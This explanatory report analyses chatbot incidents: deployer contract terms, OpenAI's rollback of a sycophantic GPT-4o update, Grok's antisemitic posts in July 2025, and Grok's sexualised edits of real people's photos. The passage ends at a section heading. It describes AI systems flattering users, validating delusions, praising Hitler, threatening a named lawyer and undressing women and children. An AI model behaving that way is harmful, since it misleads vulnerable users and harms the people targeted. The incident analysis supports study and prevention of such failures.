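Of these measures, store removal does the least to stop conversations already under way, but it puts commercial pressure on a developer that ignores complaints. That pressure is considerably weaker when only one of the two large stores acts. Apple could have asked MiniMax to restrict the app before removing it, but a store has few options besides removal when a developer doesn't answer questions.

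### Contract terms a deployer needs

A deployer can use its contract to specify who must notify whom and about what, although it can't ensure that its supplier is competent. The NIST guide already recommends stating what a supplier may do without the deployer's approval. The Tessa and Kumma incidents suggest more specific terms.

The most important clause in a vendor contract is the one requiring notice of changes. It has to define a change, because a vendor may regard a new question and answer feature as routine maintenance. A sensible definition covers the model and its version, the system prompt, the filters, the sources the chatbot searches, and any move from prewritten to generated replies. NEDA would have needed the right to approve that last change, since an email announcing an "enhanced" feature might have meant nothing to the person who received it. Notice is useful to larger companies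 too, since DPD's chatbot also failed after an update.

Advance notice of a change is of little use unless the customer has time to test it. Two weeks and access to a trial version would let a small charity try its most sensitive questions before the public does. Suppliers will want an exception for urgent security fixes, which is reasonable if they report the fixes the same day and keep the earlier version ready for a rollback.

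The contract should also name a contact and a deputy, with a telephone number that works at night, rather than just a general support address. Both need permission to change the chatbot's settings or switch it off. Otherwise, the deployer will lose the first hour while they find someone who has it.

The deployer should be able to switch off the chatbot itself, because even a good contact at the vendor may be unavailable at night. Suppose the invented retailer's chatbot sends 20 harmful replies an hour and the first complaints arrive at 8 pm. If only the vendor can stop the chatbot and its office opens at 9 am, another 260 harmful replies go out, compared with five if the retailer's own staff can switch it off by 8.15 pm. Removing the chat window from the website is enough if the chatbot isn't also answering by text message or in an app. The contract should let the deployer switch off the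 chatbot without paying a penalty or first proving that the vendor is at fault.

After the chatbot is shut off, the deployer needs its conversation logs. NEDA had screenshots from one user, but it would have needed Cass's logs to find everyone else who had received diet advice. A contractual right to receive the relevant logs within a day, along with the model version and any recent changes, would help. The contract should also say how long the vendor keeps the logs and what happens to them if the vendor goes bankrupt.

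Finally, a deployer has to plan for a supplier cutting off access before the deployer itself acts. A provider is unlikely to promise advance warning when children are at risk, and it shouldn't have to. But it can promise to give the reason for a suspension, the evidence it relied on and the conditions for restoring access. FoloToy's customers owned a bear that depended on another company's decision to keep supplying the model. A toymaker could prepare for a suspension by including a few hundred recorded stories that play without a model.

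## OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI both trains the model and runs the service, so it could contain the fault without waiting for a supplier. Staff first changed the system prompt, then rolled back the model. In a postmortem published on 2 May, OpenAI gave dates and a cause, and admitted that it had made the wrong decision. The company disclosed much more than Microsoft did about Tay. Willison, who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, likened the postmortem to a good report on a service outage.

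### Why flattery can do harm

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to produce what the user will approve of, even when it is wrong or bad for that user. In one of the sillier cases, ChatGPT told someone who had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the exchange in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

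OpenAI acknowledged that the update could also validate doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. For example, a sycophantic chatbot will improve a furious resignation letter drafted at midnight, when the writer may need a reason to wait until morning. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly. Such examples come from users who chose to share them, so they don't show how common these replies were.

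A content filter would probably miss a reply like that, just as it would probably miss Tessa's diet advice, because the danger depends on what the user has just written and how vulnerable they are. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote that serious problems could affect "a very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest 5–15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so 5% would be 25 million people, though most would presumably come to no harm.

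### What changed in training

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. Now suppose three changes each raise that share by ten percentage points. With any one or two of them the honest reply still wins, but with all three, user ratings count for 40% and the flattering reply wins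 by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then makes flattery more likely. (The numbers are invented, and new data or memory would not literally be a weight in such a sum.)

Users can give flattering replies higher ratings because people tend to like hearing they are right. In a 2023 study cited by Georgetown Law, Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, tested models trained to predict human preferences on 266 common misconceptions. The models often favoured a well-written reply that confirmed the misconception over a more accurate one.

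OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish how much each change had contributed. It said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described ratings as part of how the company normally teaches its models and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

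### Why the checks before launch missed it

OpenAI ran the update through offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions on subjects such as maths and coding. The results generally looked good. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could cause and the model's answers to high-stakes questions about health or suicide.

OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy, but none of the tests required for launch measured it, as Nolan notes in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (2025). Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI said it had research under way on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its launch process. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have had such tests,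 but also asks what they would have shown.

The company also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users a new version and compare their ratings and habits with everyone else's. The sycophancy probably helped the update pass these tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Nolan, guessed that people prefer flattering answers when they compare two replies but come to hate constant flattery. If so, releasing HH more slowly would not have helped much unless OpenAI had also changed what it measured.

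Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in the A/B tests had liked it. The company later called launching it the wrong decision, and Willison considered this the biggest mistake.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, the company had identified sycophancy as a possible problem before launch and could have spent a few days testing for it. A vague feeling that something was off would have been much harder to act on, since testers must sometimes feel that way about updates that turn out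 fine.

### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI gave days rather than exact times, so the elapsed times below are approximate.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Time since rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update | 0 |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users | 1 day |
| Sunday 27 April | It is clear to OpenAI that the model is misbehaving | 3 days |
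| Late Sunday night | Staff change the system prompt | 3½ days |
| Monday 28 April | The rollback begins | 4 days |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finishes | 5 days |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the postmortem | 8 days |

The time to detect was therefore about three days, the time to contain about three and a half, and the time to mitigate about five. Users started complaining on social media almost immediately, while OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring feedback and usage. Once the company accepted that there was a problem, it acted in less than a day.

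OpenAI changed the system prompt first because staff could do so without deploying a different model. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces both versions from copies that a user had extracted. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

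An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, announced a new system prompt as the first fix and blamed the original prompt for the behaviour. OpenAI later confirmed that the original prompt's wording about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. The team had contained part of the problem before it knew the cause, which is how containment is supposed to work, but its public explanation was premature.

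OpenAI said that the new prompt removed much of the negative impact, but published no measurements. The prompt was unlikely to be enough, because the update had changed the model's parameters, and an instruction to be honest competes with what the model has learned about which replies score well. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the safety of a later model, acknowledges that system prompts affect a model's replies less than further training does.

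The rollback took about 24 hours, which OpenAI attributed to the need to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. OpenAI did not elaborate, but replacing a model used by hundreds of millions of people means loading the old version onto many servers while they continue to answer questions, and doing this everywhere at once could have caused an outage. On Tuesday Altman wrote that the rollback had started the night before and was complete for free users, with paying users to follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

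Restoring the old model did not help people who had already acted on the new one's advice. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had told users that they had received replies that OpenAI itself said raised safety concerns. A blog post will reach journalists and programmers, but someone who stopped taking medication after a conversation with ChatGPT may never see it. A notice in ChatGPT to everyone who had used the model that weekend would have reached many more of the people at risk.

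### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI described the version it restored, which was released in late March and known internally as GG, as more balanced. However, Altman had written that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. An older version without the fault would have been safer in this respect but worse for the many people who used ChatGPT for work.

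Earlier signs of trouble had appeared in March, when Altman and other executives received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not for signs of psychological distress, so they could not see how widespread the problem was. If the incident began with the emails rather than with HH, detection took weeks instead of days.

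The recovery time also depends on what counts as a correction. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 105 days after the April update began to reach users. During training, OpenAI had scored the model's replies for sycophancy and rewarded it for avoiding it. In offline tests, GPT-5's standard version scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These reductions suggest that much of the sycophancy had remained after the rollback.

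These are OpenAI's own figures, and they may overstate the new model's improvement. Training against a sycophancy score can teach a model to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, similarly objects that subtler sycophancy may be more dangerous because users don't notice it. The commentary still calls the change a large improvement in the short term, which seems fair. OpenAI said that it would continue working on the problem.

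Some outside evidence supports the improvement. In October 2025, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

### What became of the promised changes

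In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and the GPT-5 results show that it started measuring sycophancy. Georgetown Law objected in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. The GPT-5 figures, which appeared a week later, partly answer the first objection but not the second.

OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. This may be the most important promise, because it addresses the decision to release HH. It is hard to check, however, since the public will not normally hear about a model OpenAI decides not to release. A third promise, to let volunteers try an early "alpha" version, applied only "in some cases", so OpenAI could skip this step for any given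 update without breaking the promise.

Commercial pressure remained strong. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal in a linked memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because they find ChatGPT useful. Many surely do, but HH had also done well on return visits, and the number of visits alone doesn't show whether users are satisfied or dependent.

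Customer objections also made GPT-4o harder to withdraw. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some customers had become attached to the model and found its replacement cold. OpenAI later let users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and choose among several personalities, as it had promised after the April incident. These settings let people choose the tone they like, but the people most likely to choose constant agreement may be those who benefit least from it.

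OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It gave two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). That figure may understate the model's popularity, since free users could not choose it. Some people tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). OpenAI kept the model available through its API, so other companies could still use it in their products.

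### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Raine died on 11 April, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, before the April update reached anyone, so the case concerns GPT-4o more generally and a faster rollback would not have affected it. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve and said its top priority was to avoid making "a hard moment worse", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

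More suits followed. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered twelve of them to proceed together (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026), an arrangement OpenAI supported. In their memorandum requesting it, the plaintiffs listed "heightened sycophancy" among the features they say OpenAI designed to make users psychologically dependent. By August 2026, a different judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

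Eight US states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. The states also accuse the company of rushing from one model to the next without enough safety testing.

These are allegations, and OpenAI gives a quite different account of the April update. It says it made a mistake in balancing reward signals and reversed it within days. The public evidence suggests that the company chose the version people liked and returned to most, over the doubts of its own testers, but not that anyone there wanted a sycophantic chatbot. Georgetown Law asked who had approved the release and what OpenAI knew about sycophancy beforehand. The answers may eventually come out in the lawsuits, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents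 that OpenAI left out of its postmortem.

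## Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

In May and July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had to deal with faults in the instructions given to its chatbot Grok, whereas the fault in OpenAI's April update was in the model itself. Grok replies in public on the social network X when someone tags it in a post, and users had begun asking it to settle arguments, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Because xAI trained the model, ran the bot and owned X, it could change the instructions, switch off replies and delete posts without asking another company.

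### The May incident and the promises that followed

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide, in replies to unrelated questions, including one about the New York Knicks' roster. xAI said that someone had bypassed its code review and made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The company restored the earlier prompt.

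xAI didn't name the person responsible or publish the altered prompt. When users asked Grok, it produced a supposed instruction to accept the genocide claim as real, even in answers to unrelated questions. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that a chatbot is not a reliable source about itself, so this instruction may be invented.

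xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. One of the company's founders blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and had pushed through an unapproved prompt change, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

After the May incident, xAI promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. It also promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers its automated systems had missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, and began doing so on 16 May. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, wondered whether this would be useful or "transparency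 theater that ends quickly". xAI was still publishing the prompts in July, and outsiders were still using them to trace changes.

### From the first posts to the apology

In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. On 21 June he invited X users to supply "divisive facts" for Grok's training, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the network's recommendation software. On 4 July he said that Grok had improved significantly.

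The times below are Pacific. They come mostly from xAI's public explanation, which a Dutch-language web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces.

| Date in July 2025 | Event | Time since the code update |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 July | Grok repeats an antisemitic stereotype about Hollywood | Before it |
| 6 July | xAI publishes a rewritten system prompt | Before it |
| 7 July, about 11 PM | xAI updates code that feeds text to the bot | 0 |
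| 8 July, morning | Staff notice bad replies and start to investigate | Less than 13 hours |
| 8 July, about 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot's replies on X | About 16 hours |
| 8 July, by 6:08 PM | xAI says it is removing posts and blocking hate speech | About 19 hours |
| Night of 8 July | xAI removes a line from the published prompt | About a day |
| Night of 9 July | xAI launches Grok 4 | About two days |
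| Night of 11–12 July | xAI apologises and explains | About four days |
| About 12 July | Grok is replying on X again | Four to five days |

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, endorsed violence against Jews and called itself 'MechaHitler', the name of a video-game version of Hitler. It also made antisemitic remarks about a woman in a screenshot from a video, whom it had matched to an apparently unrelated X account. Grok linked the woman to floods that had just happened, but NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what looked like the same video to 2021.

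Other users got Grok to write about breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a lawyer in Minnesota, and assaulting him. Stancil told Saeedy (*Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, 2025) that there were hundreds of such posts. The posts were more than offensive speech because they named a real person and were visible to anyone who might want to hurt him.

*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a letter to Musk published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, says that Grok repeated one antisemitic phrase more than 100 times in an hour. Even if xAI's staff noticed the problem only at noon, Grok kept posting for more than three hours afterwards. At 100 an hour, that would be another 300 posts with this phrase alone, although the letter may describe the worst hour. Like Tay, Grok was posting in public, so anyone could see without logs that it should be stopped.

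xAI combined several measures from the published procedures. It deleted posts, disabled the reply feature and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) carried that announcement about three hours after replies stopped. Owning X made the deletions easier than they would have been for a company that had to ask another platform, though screenshots stayed in circulation.

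NPR reports that Grok stopped posting text on the afternoon of 8 July but kept producing images for a while. This left a gap in the reply restriction, because an image can contain a written reply.

xAI's figure of 16 hours runs from the code update, not from the first harmful output. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) dates the Hollywood post to 5 July, while The Forward places it on Sunday, 6 July. Counted from that post, the time to contain was somewhere between one and a half and three and a half days. One post that repeats a stereotype is much less alarming than praise for Hitler, but it was an early warning, and it came from a bot that had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic in June, according to eWeek.

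### How the instructions made Grok copy its surroundings

xAI said that its update of 7 July unintentionally added a set of old instructions to the text that the model reads before it replies. The company called the change "upstream" because it happened before the text reached the model.

Most of these eleven instructions were harmless, such as the one to reply in the language of the post. xAI blamed three, which told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human in an engaging way without repeating what the post said.

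Because these instructions told Grok to reflect a thread's tone, they would produce a chatty reply in a thread about football but make Grok join in where people were insulting Jews. xAI said the instructions made Grok prioritize earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly, and reinforced any hate speech already there. The rule against repetition may have made this worse, since a bot that has to match an insulting post without repeating it might come up with a new insult. Other people could then answer Grok's reply and tag Grok again, giving it a more hateful thread to match.

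xAI found the three instructions through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to see whether a fault disappears. These can mislead when several parts cause the same fault. If any of the three instructions was enough to produce hateful replies, taking them out one at a time would leave the fault in place each time and make all three look innocent. Engineers therefore have to test combinations as well, and eleven instructions have 2,048 possible combinations. Each needs many repeats because the model's replies vary. xAI said it had run several experiments, but didn't publish their design or results.

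### What the evidence can and cannot settle

Outside evidence supports parts of xAI's account. Three sentences in the added instructions, on being sceptical and sticking to "truth-seeking and neutrality", match the prompt xAI had published on 16 May word for word. This fits the claim that an update brought back old text. xAI also said no other service using its models was affected. *No Grok No*, a commentary written before the company's explanation, had already observed that the reports concerned the public bot and not the private version of Grok. If the model alone had been at fault, the private version should have misbehaved too.

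A code update on the night of 7 July can't have caused a post made on 5 or 6 July. The earlier post answered a leading question about which group ran Hollywood, so it may have been an isolated bad reply that Grok might also have given by chance in June. But xAI changed several things that week, and any of them could have made such replies more likely.

Many observers blamed the rewritten prompt of 6 July, which looked convincing because the timing fitted. The prompt told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective views from the media were biased. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* credits the published prompts with letting outsiders see these lines appear and xAI then remove the first. But the instructions that xAI later blamed weren't in the published prompt, so outsiders couldn't have found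 them there.

*No Grok No* doubts that the "politically incorrect" line could have caused the outburst on its own, and considers further training a more likely cause. It also quotes a user, Wyatt Walls, who noted that a larger prompt change two days earlier had removed warnings about X posts and search results. xAI itself complained that Grok had become too susceptible to X posts, so removing the warnings may have weakened a safeguard just before the old instructions came back. If Grok had run on all eleven instructions in the spring without a comparable outburst, an additional cause like these would be likely, but xAI hasn't said when it last used them.

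#### Whether users provoked the posts

On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That is partly true, since neo-Nazi accounts goaded it and the people who asked about Stancil wanted violent replies. But Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. According to Maginative (2025), a user had asked Grok only to identify the woman in the screenshot, and Grok added the remark about her surname.

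xAI's explanation can cover some unprompted hate, because one of the three instructions encouraged Grok to offend whatever the thread was like. Copying the tone of a thread explains less when the thread isn't hateful. It is difficult to tell from screenshots which cases were which. *No Grok No* notes that people had selected the worst examples and that a message to Grok could contain invisible instructions, so a reply that looks unprompted may not have been.

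Complying with users' prompts is also a weak defence for a bot that posts in public, because the people it insults or threatens haven't agreed to take part. Musk's remark describes a fault in Grok as much as in its users.

#### Whether the model was at fault

xAI wrote that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. On the same day, 12 July, Musk posted that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He said that the next foundation model should be much better.

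These statements point to different causes, but both could be true. The old instructions may have triggered the posts, while the model's training determined what Grok wrote when it tried to be provocative. Besides the events of 8 July, Musk was describing the wider problem of steering Grok between two political extremes. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised by toxic output from models trained on unfiltered online text.

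Before xAI published its explanation, an expert quoted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* thought a real fix would probably require retraining, and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids". If xAI is right about the trigger, deleting the old instructions was a proper fix for the posts, though it would have left the model's underlying tendencies in place.

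To settle the matter, someone would have to give the July model the same posts with and without the old instructions, under both the old and the rewritten prompt, and count the hateful replies. xAI could do this, and its ablations may have come close. Outsiders don't have that version of the bot, and many of the original posts are gone. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of public conversations with Grok, treats its measured rate of toxic replies as a minimum because X may have removed the worst ones before they were collected.

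The code update probably caused most of the sudden deterioration on 8 July, but not all of Grok's antisemitic output that week. It remains unknown how much the rewritten prompt, the model and determined users each contributed.

### Grok 4 finds the earlier scandal

xAI launched Grok 4 about a day after switching off the bot. It did so without publishing a safety report, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, although the company said it had tested the model internally.

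Within days, Grok 4 was telling some users that its surname was "MechaHitler", the name Grok had called itself on 8 July. It had found the name in a meme about the earlier incident. xAI had deleted posts and old instructions, but it couldn't delete the jokes and news coverage on other websites. The more attention an incident attracts, the more likely a chatbot with web search is to find it when someone asks about the chatbot.

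Such a fault can also keep itself going when users post screenshots of the bad answer and the resulting discussion becomes new search results. Testing Grok 4 only on the threads from 8 July would probably have missed the fault, because "What is your surname?" looks harmless and had nothing to do with those threads. After a widely reported incident, a company should also ask its chatbot about its name, opinions and recent past, with web search switched on.

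The same tendency to search external sources for its identity caused another fault in Grok 4. When a user asked what it thought about a subject, it sometimes searched for the views of Musk or xAI and tried to align its answer with them. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes one such search, on US immigration policy. Grok 4 didn't search for Musk's opinions when asked for the best type of mango.

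xAI fixed this with a line in the system prompt that told the model to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The line that fixed the surname fault also told it to avoid searching for information about itself. xAI later added the words "even when asked", as Willison recorded, presumably because users could still get it to search by requesting it. The restriction has a cost, since a chatbot that won't look itself up may be unable to tell a curious user what happened in July.

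xAI also failed to carry one of its earlier corrections over to the new model. It had removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok 3's prompt on the night of 8 July, but Grok 4's prompt still had a similar permission. If xAI no longer thought the line was dangerous, it could have said so. Otherwise, it should have checked every product that used the same wording before launching another.

### The May safeguards after July

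xAI called the July outburst an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The particular code error may well have been. But it was the third time in five months that xAI had blamed bad answers on instructions that shouldn't have reached the bot, and the second in less than eight weeks.

The promised review was meant to stop employees from editing the prompt on their own. In July, xAI blamed not an unauthorised employee but a software update that added text to the prompt from elsewhere. A review of the prompt file can't catch such text, because other code adds it later. xAI didn't say whether anyone had reviewed the update or whether the new review rules covered it.

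The July change may also have bypassed xAI's normal tests. xAI said that it tests each new version of the model together with the bot before connecting them, including with different kinds of X users, but the July change involved no new model. xAI could detect such a change by comparing the standing instructions that reach the model with the approved version, for example by using a hash. This check could have set off an alarm at 11 PM on 7 July, before Grok sent any replies under the old instructions.

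The round-the-clock team's role is less clear. The update went live late in the evening, and staff noticed bad replies the next morning. Perhaps the replies were still rare overnight, the team missed them, or it wasn't yet working at night. In its explanation, xAI said that technical staff monitor Grok and that feedback from X users helps significantly, but it didn't mention the new team.

From the outside, publishing the prompts appears to have worked better than xAI's other promises. It showed the public what xAI had officially told Grok to do, including the line the company quickly withdrew. But people reasonably assumed the published prompt was everything the model had been told, which made an incomplete explanation look complete.

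The May measures mostly addressed how the previous fault had been introduced. A filter on finished replies might have blocked the harmful ones in both incidents, regardless of who or what had changed the instructions, but xAI did not announce one until 8 July. Filters make mistakes, but on X the software can check a whole reply before posting it, and few users would notice a delay of a second or two.

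After July, xAI said it had deleted the old instructions, simulated the threads that had gone wrong, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It gave no test results, so these changes are about as hard to verify as those it promised in May. A former engineer, Devin Kim, has since alleged that xAI ignored internal warnings. According to The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026), Kim says he reported that Grok tended to discriminate against certain racial groups, and that he was fired in September 2025 before a planned safety presentation to company leaders. No court has tested these claims, and it is unclear from the article whether the warnings came before July.

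By June 2026, xAI had a written incident procedure in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). It lists automatic alerts, public comments on X and escalation by employees as ways to discover a problem, and allows a temporary full shutdown while staff develop a narrower response. The framework focuses on severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it is unclear whether a burst of hateful posts would count as a critical incident. It sets no time limits for containment and says only that xAI "may" carry out a postmortem.

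## Grok's sexualised images of real people, December 2025 to January 2026

In January 2026, when users were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, xAI limited the function in stages over two weeks. It did not switch off Grok's replies on X, as it had done within a day in July 2025. Outside groups counted the images in the meantime, so the scale of the harm is much clearer than it was with Tay or Bing Chat.

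### Two weeks of partial limits

Users had been getting Grok to remove women's clothes in photographs since at least May 2025. They replied to a photo on X with a short request, and Grok publicly posted the altered version. In late December X made this easier with a one-click editing feature, according to *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate.

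On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

| Date in January 2026 | Step | What it stopped | What it left open |
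|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X promises action against illegal content | Little, since Grok kept making images | Every way of using Grok |
| 8–9 | Grok's account on X makes images only for paying users | Requests to the account from everyone else | Paying users, X's edit button, Grok's website and app |
| 10–16 | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines block Grok | Ordinary use of Grok in those countries | Users elsewhere |
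| 14 | X announces technical limits on images of real people in revealing clothing | Most requests to the account for bikinis | Some other tight clothing, Grok's website and app |

X first warned users, through a spokesperson, that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as anyone who uploaded it. The threat may have deterred some users, but X could penalise them only after the image had been made. Meanwhile, journalists who asked about the problem received the reply "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026).

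Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that the restriction to paying users was meant to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. X called the restriction an "extra layer of protection", according to Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group that analysed the requests, saw some sense in this because subscribers have usually given billing details, which help X identify them and enforce a ban. But CIR also objected that X was turning abuse into a paid feature. According to CIR's *Grok'd*, anyone could still use Grok's website anonymously, without a login or payment, and where it asked for the user's age, ticking a box was enough. A staff member found that the site would even edit a childhood photo of them to show them in a bikini.

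Conger and colleagues found that the restriction significantly reduced the number of images. They estimated that Grok had been posting an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, had contacted X about the problem on 5 January (Ofcom, 2026). If X had imposed even this restriction that day instead of three days later, it might have prevented several hundred thousand images.

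Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines on 16 January. A block in Indonesia doesn't stop someone in another country from altering an Indonesian woman's photo, so the main effect of the blocks was probably to put pressure on X. All three governments had restored access by 1 February, Malaysia and the Philippines after the company added or promised safeguards.

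On 14 January, X announced two limits. The first was that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user, including subscribers. The second was that X would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where generating them is illegal. Because the second limit depends on the user's location, it does not protect a woman in Britain from requests made in a country without such a law.

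On 15 January The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that the editing limit wasn't working yet. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X seems to have blocked the requests that made the news while still letting people alter strangers' photos in similar ways.

Neither limit covered Grok's own website and app. By 19 March xAI had also restricted image generation there to subscribers, more than two months after it did so for the Grok account on X.

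### How outsiders counted the images

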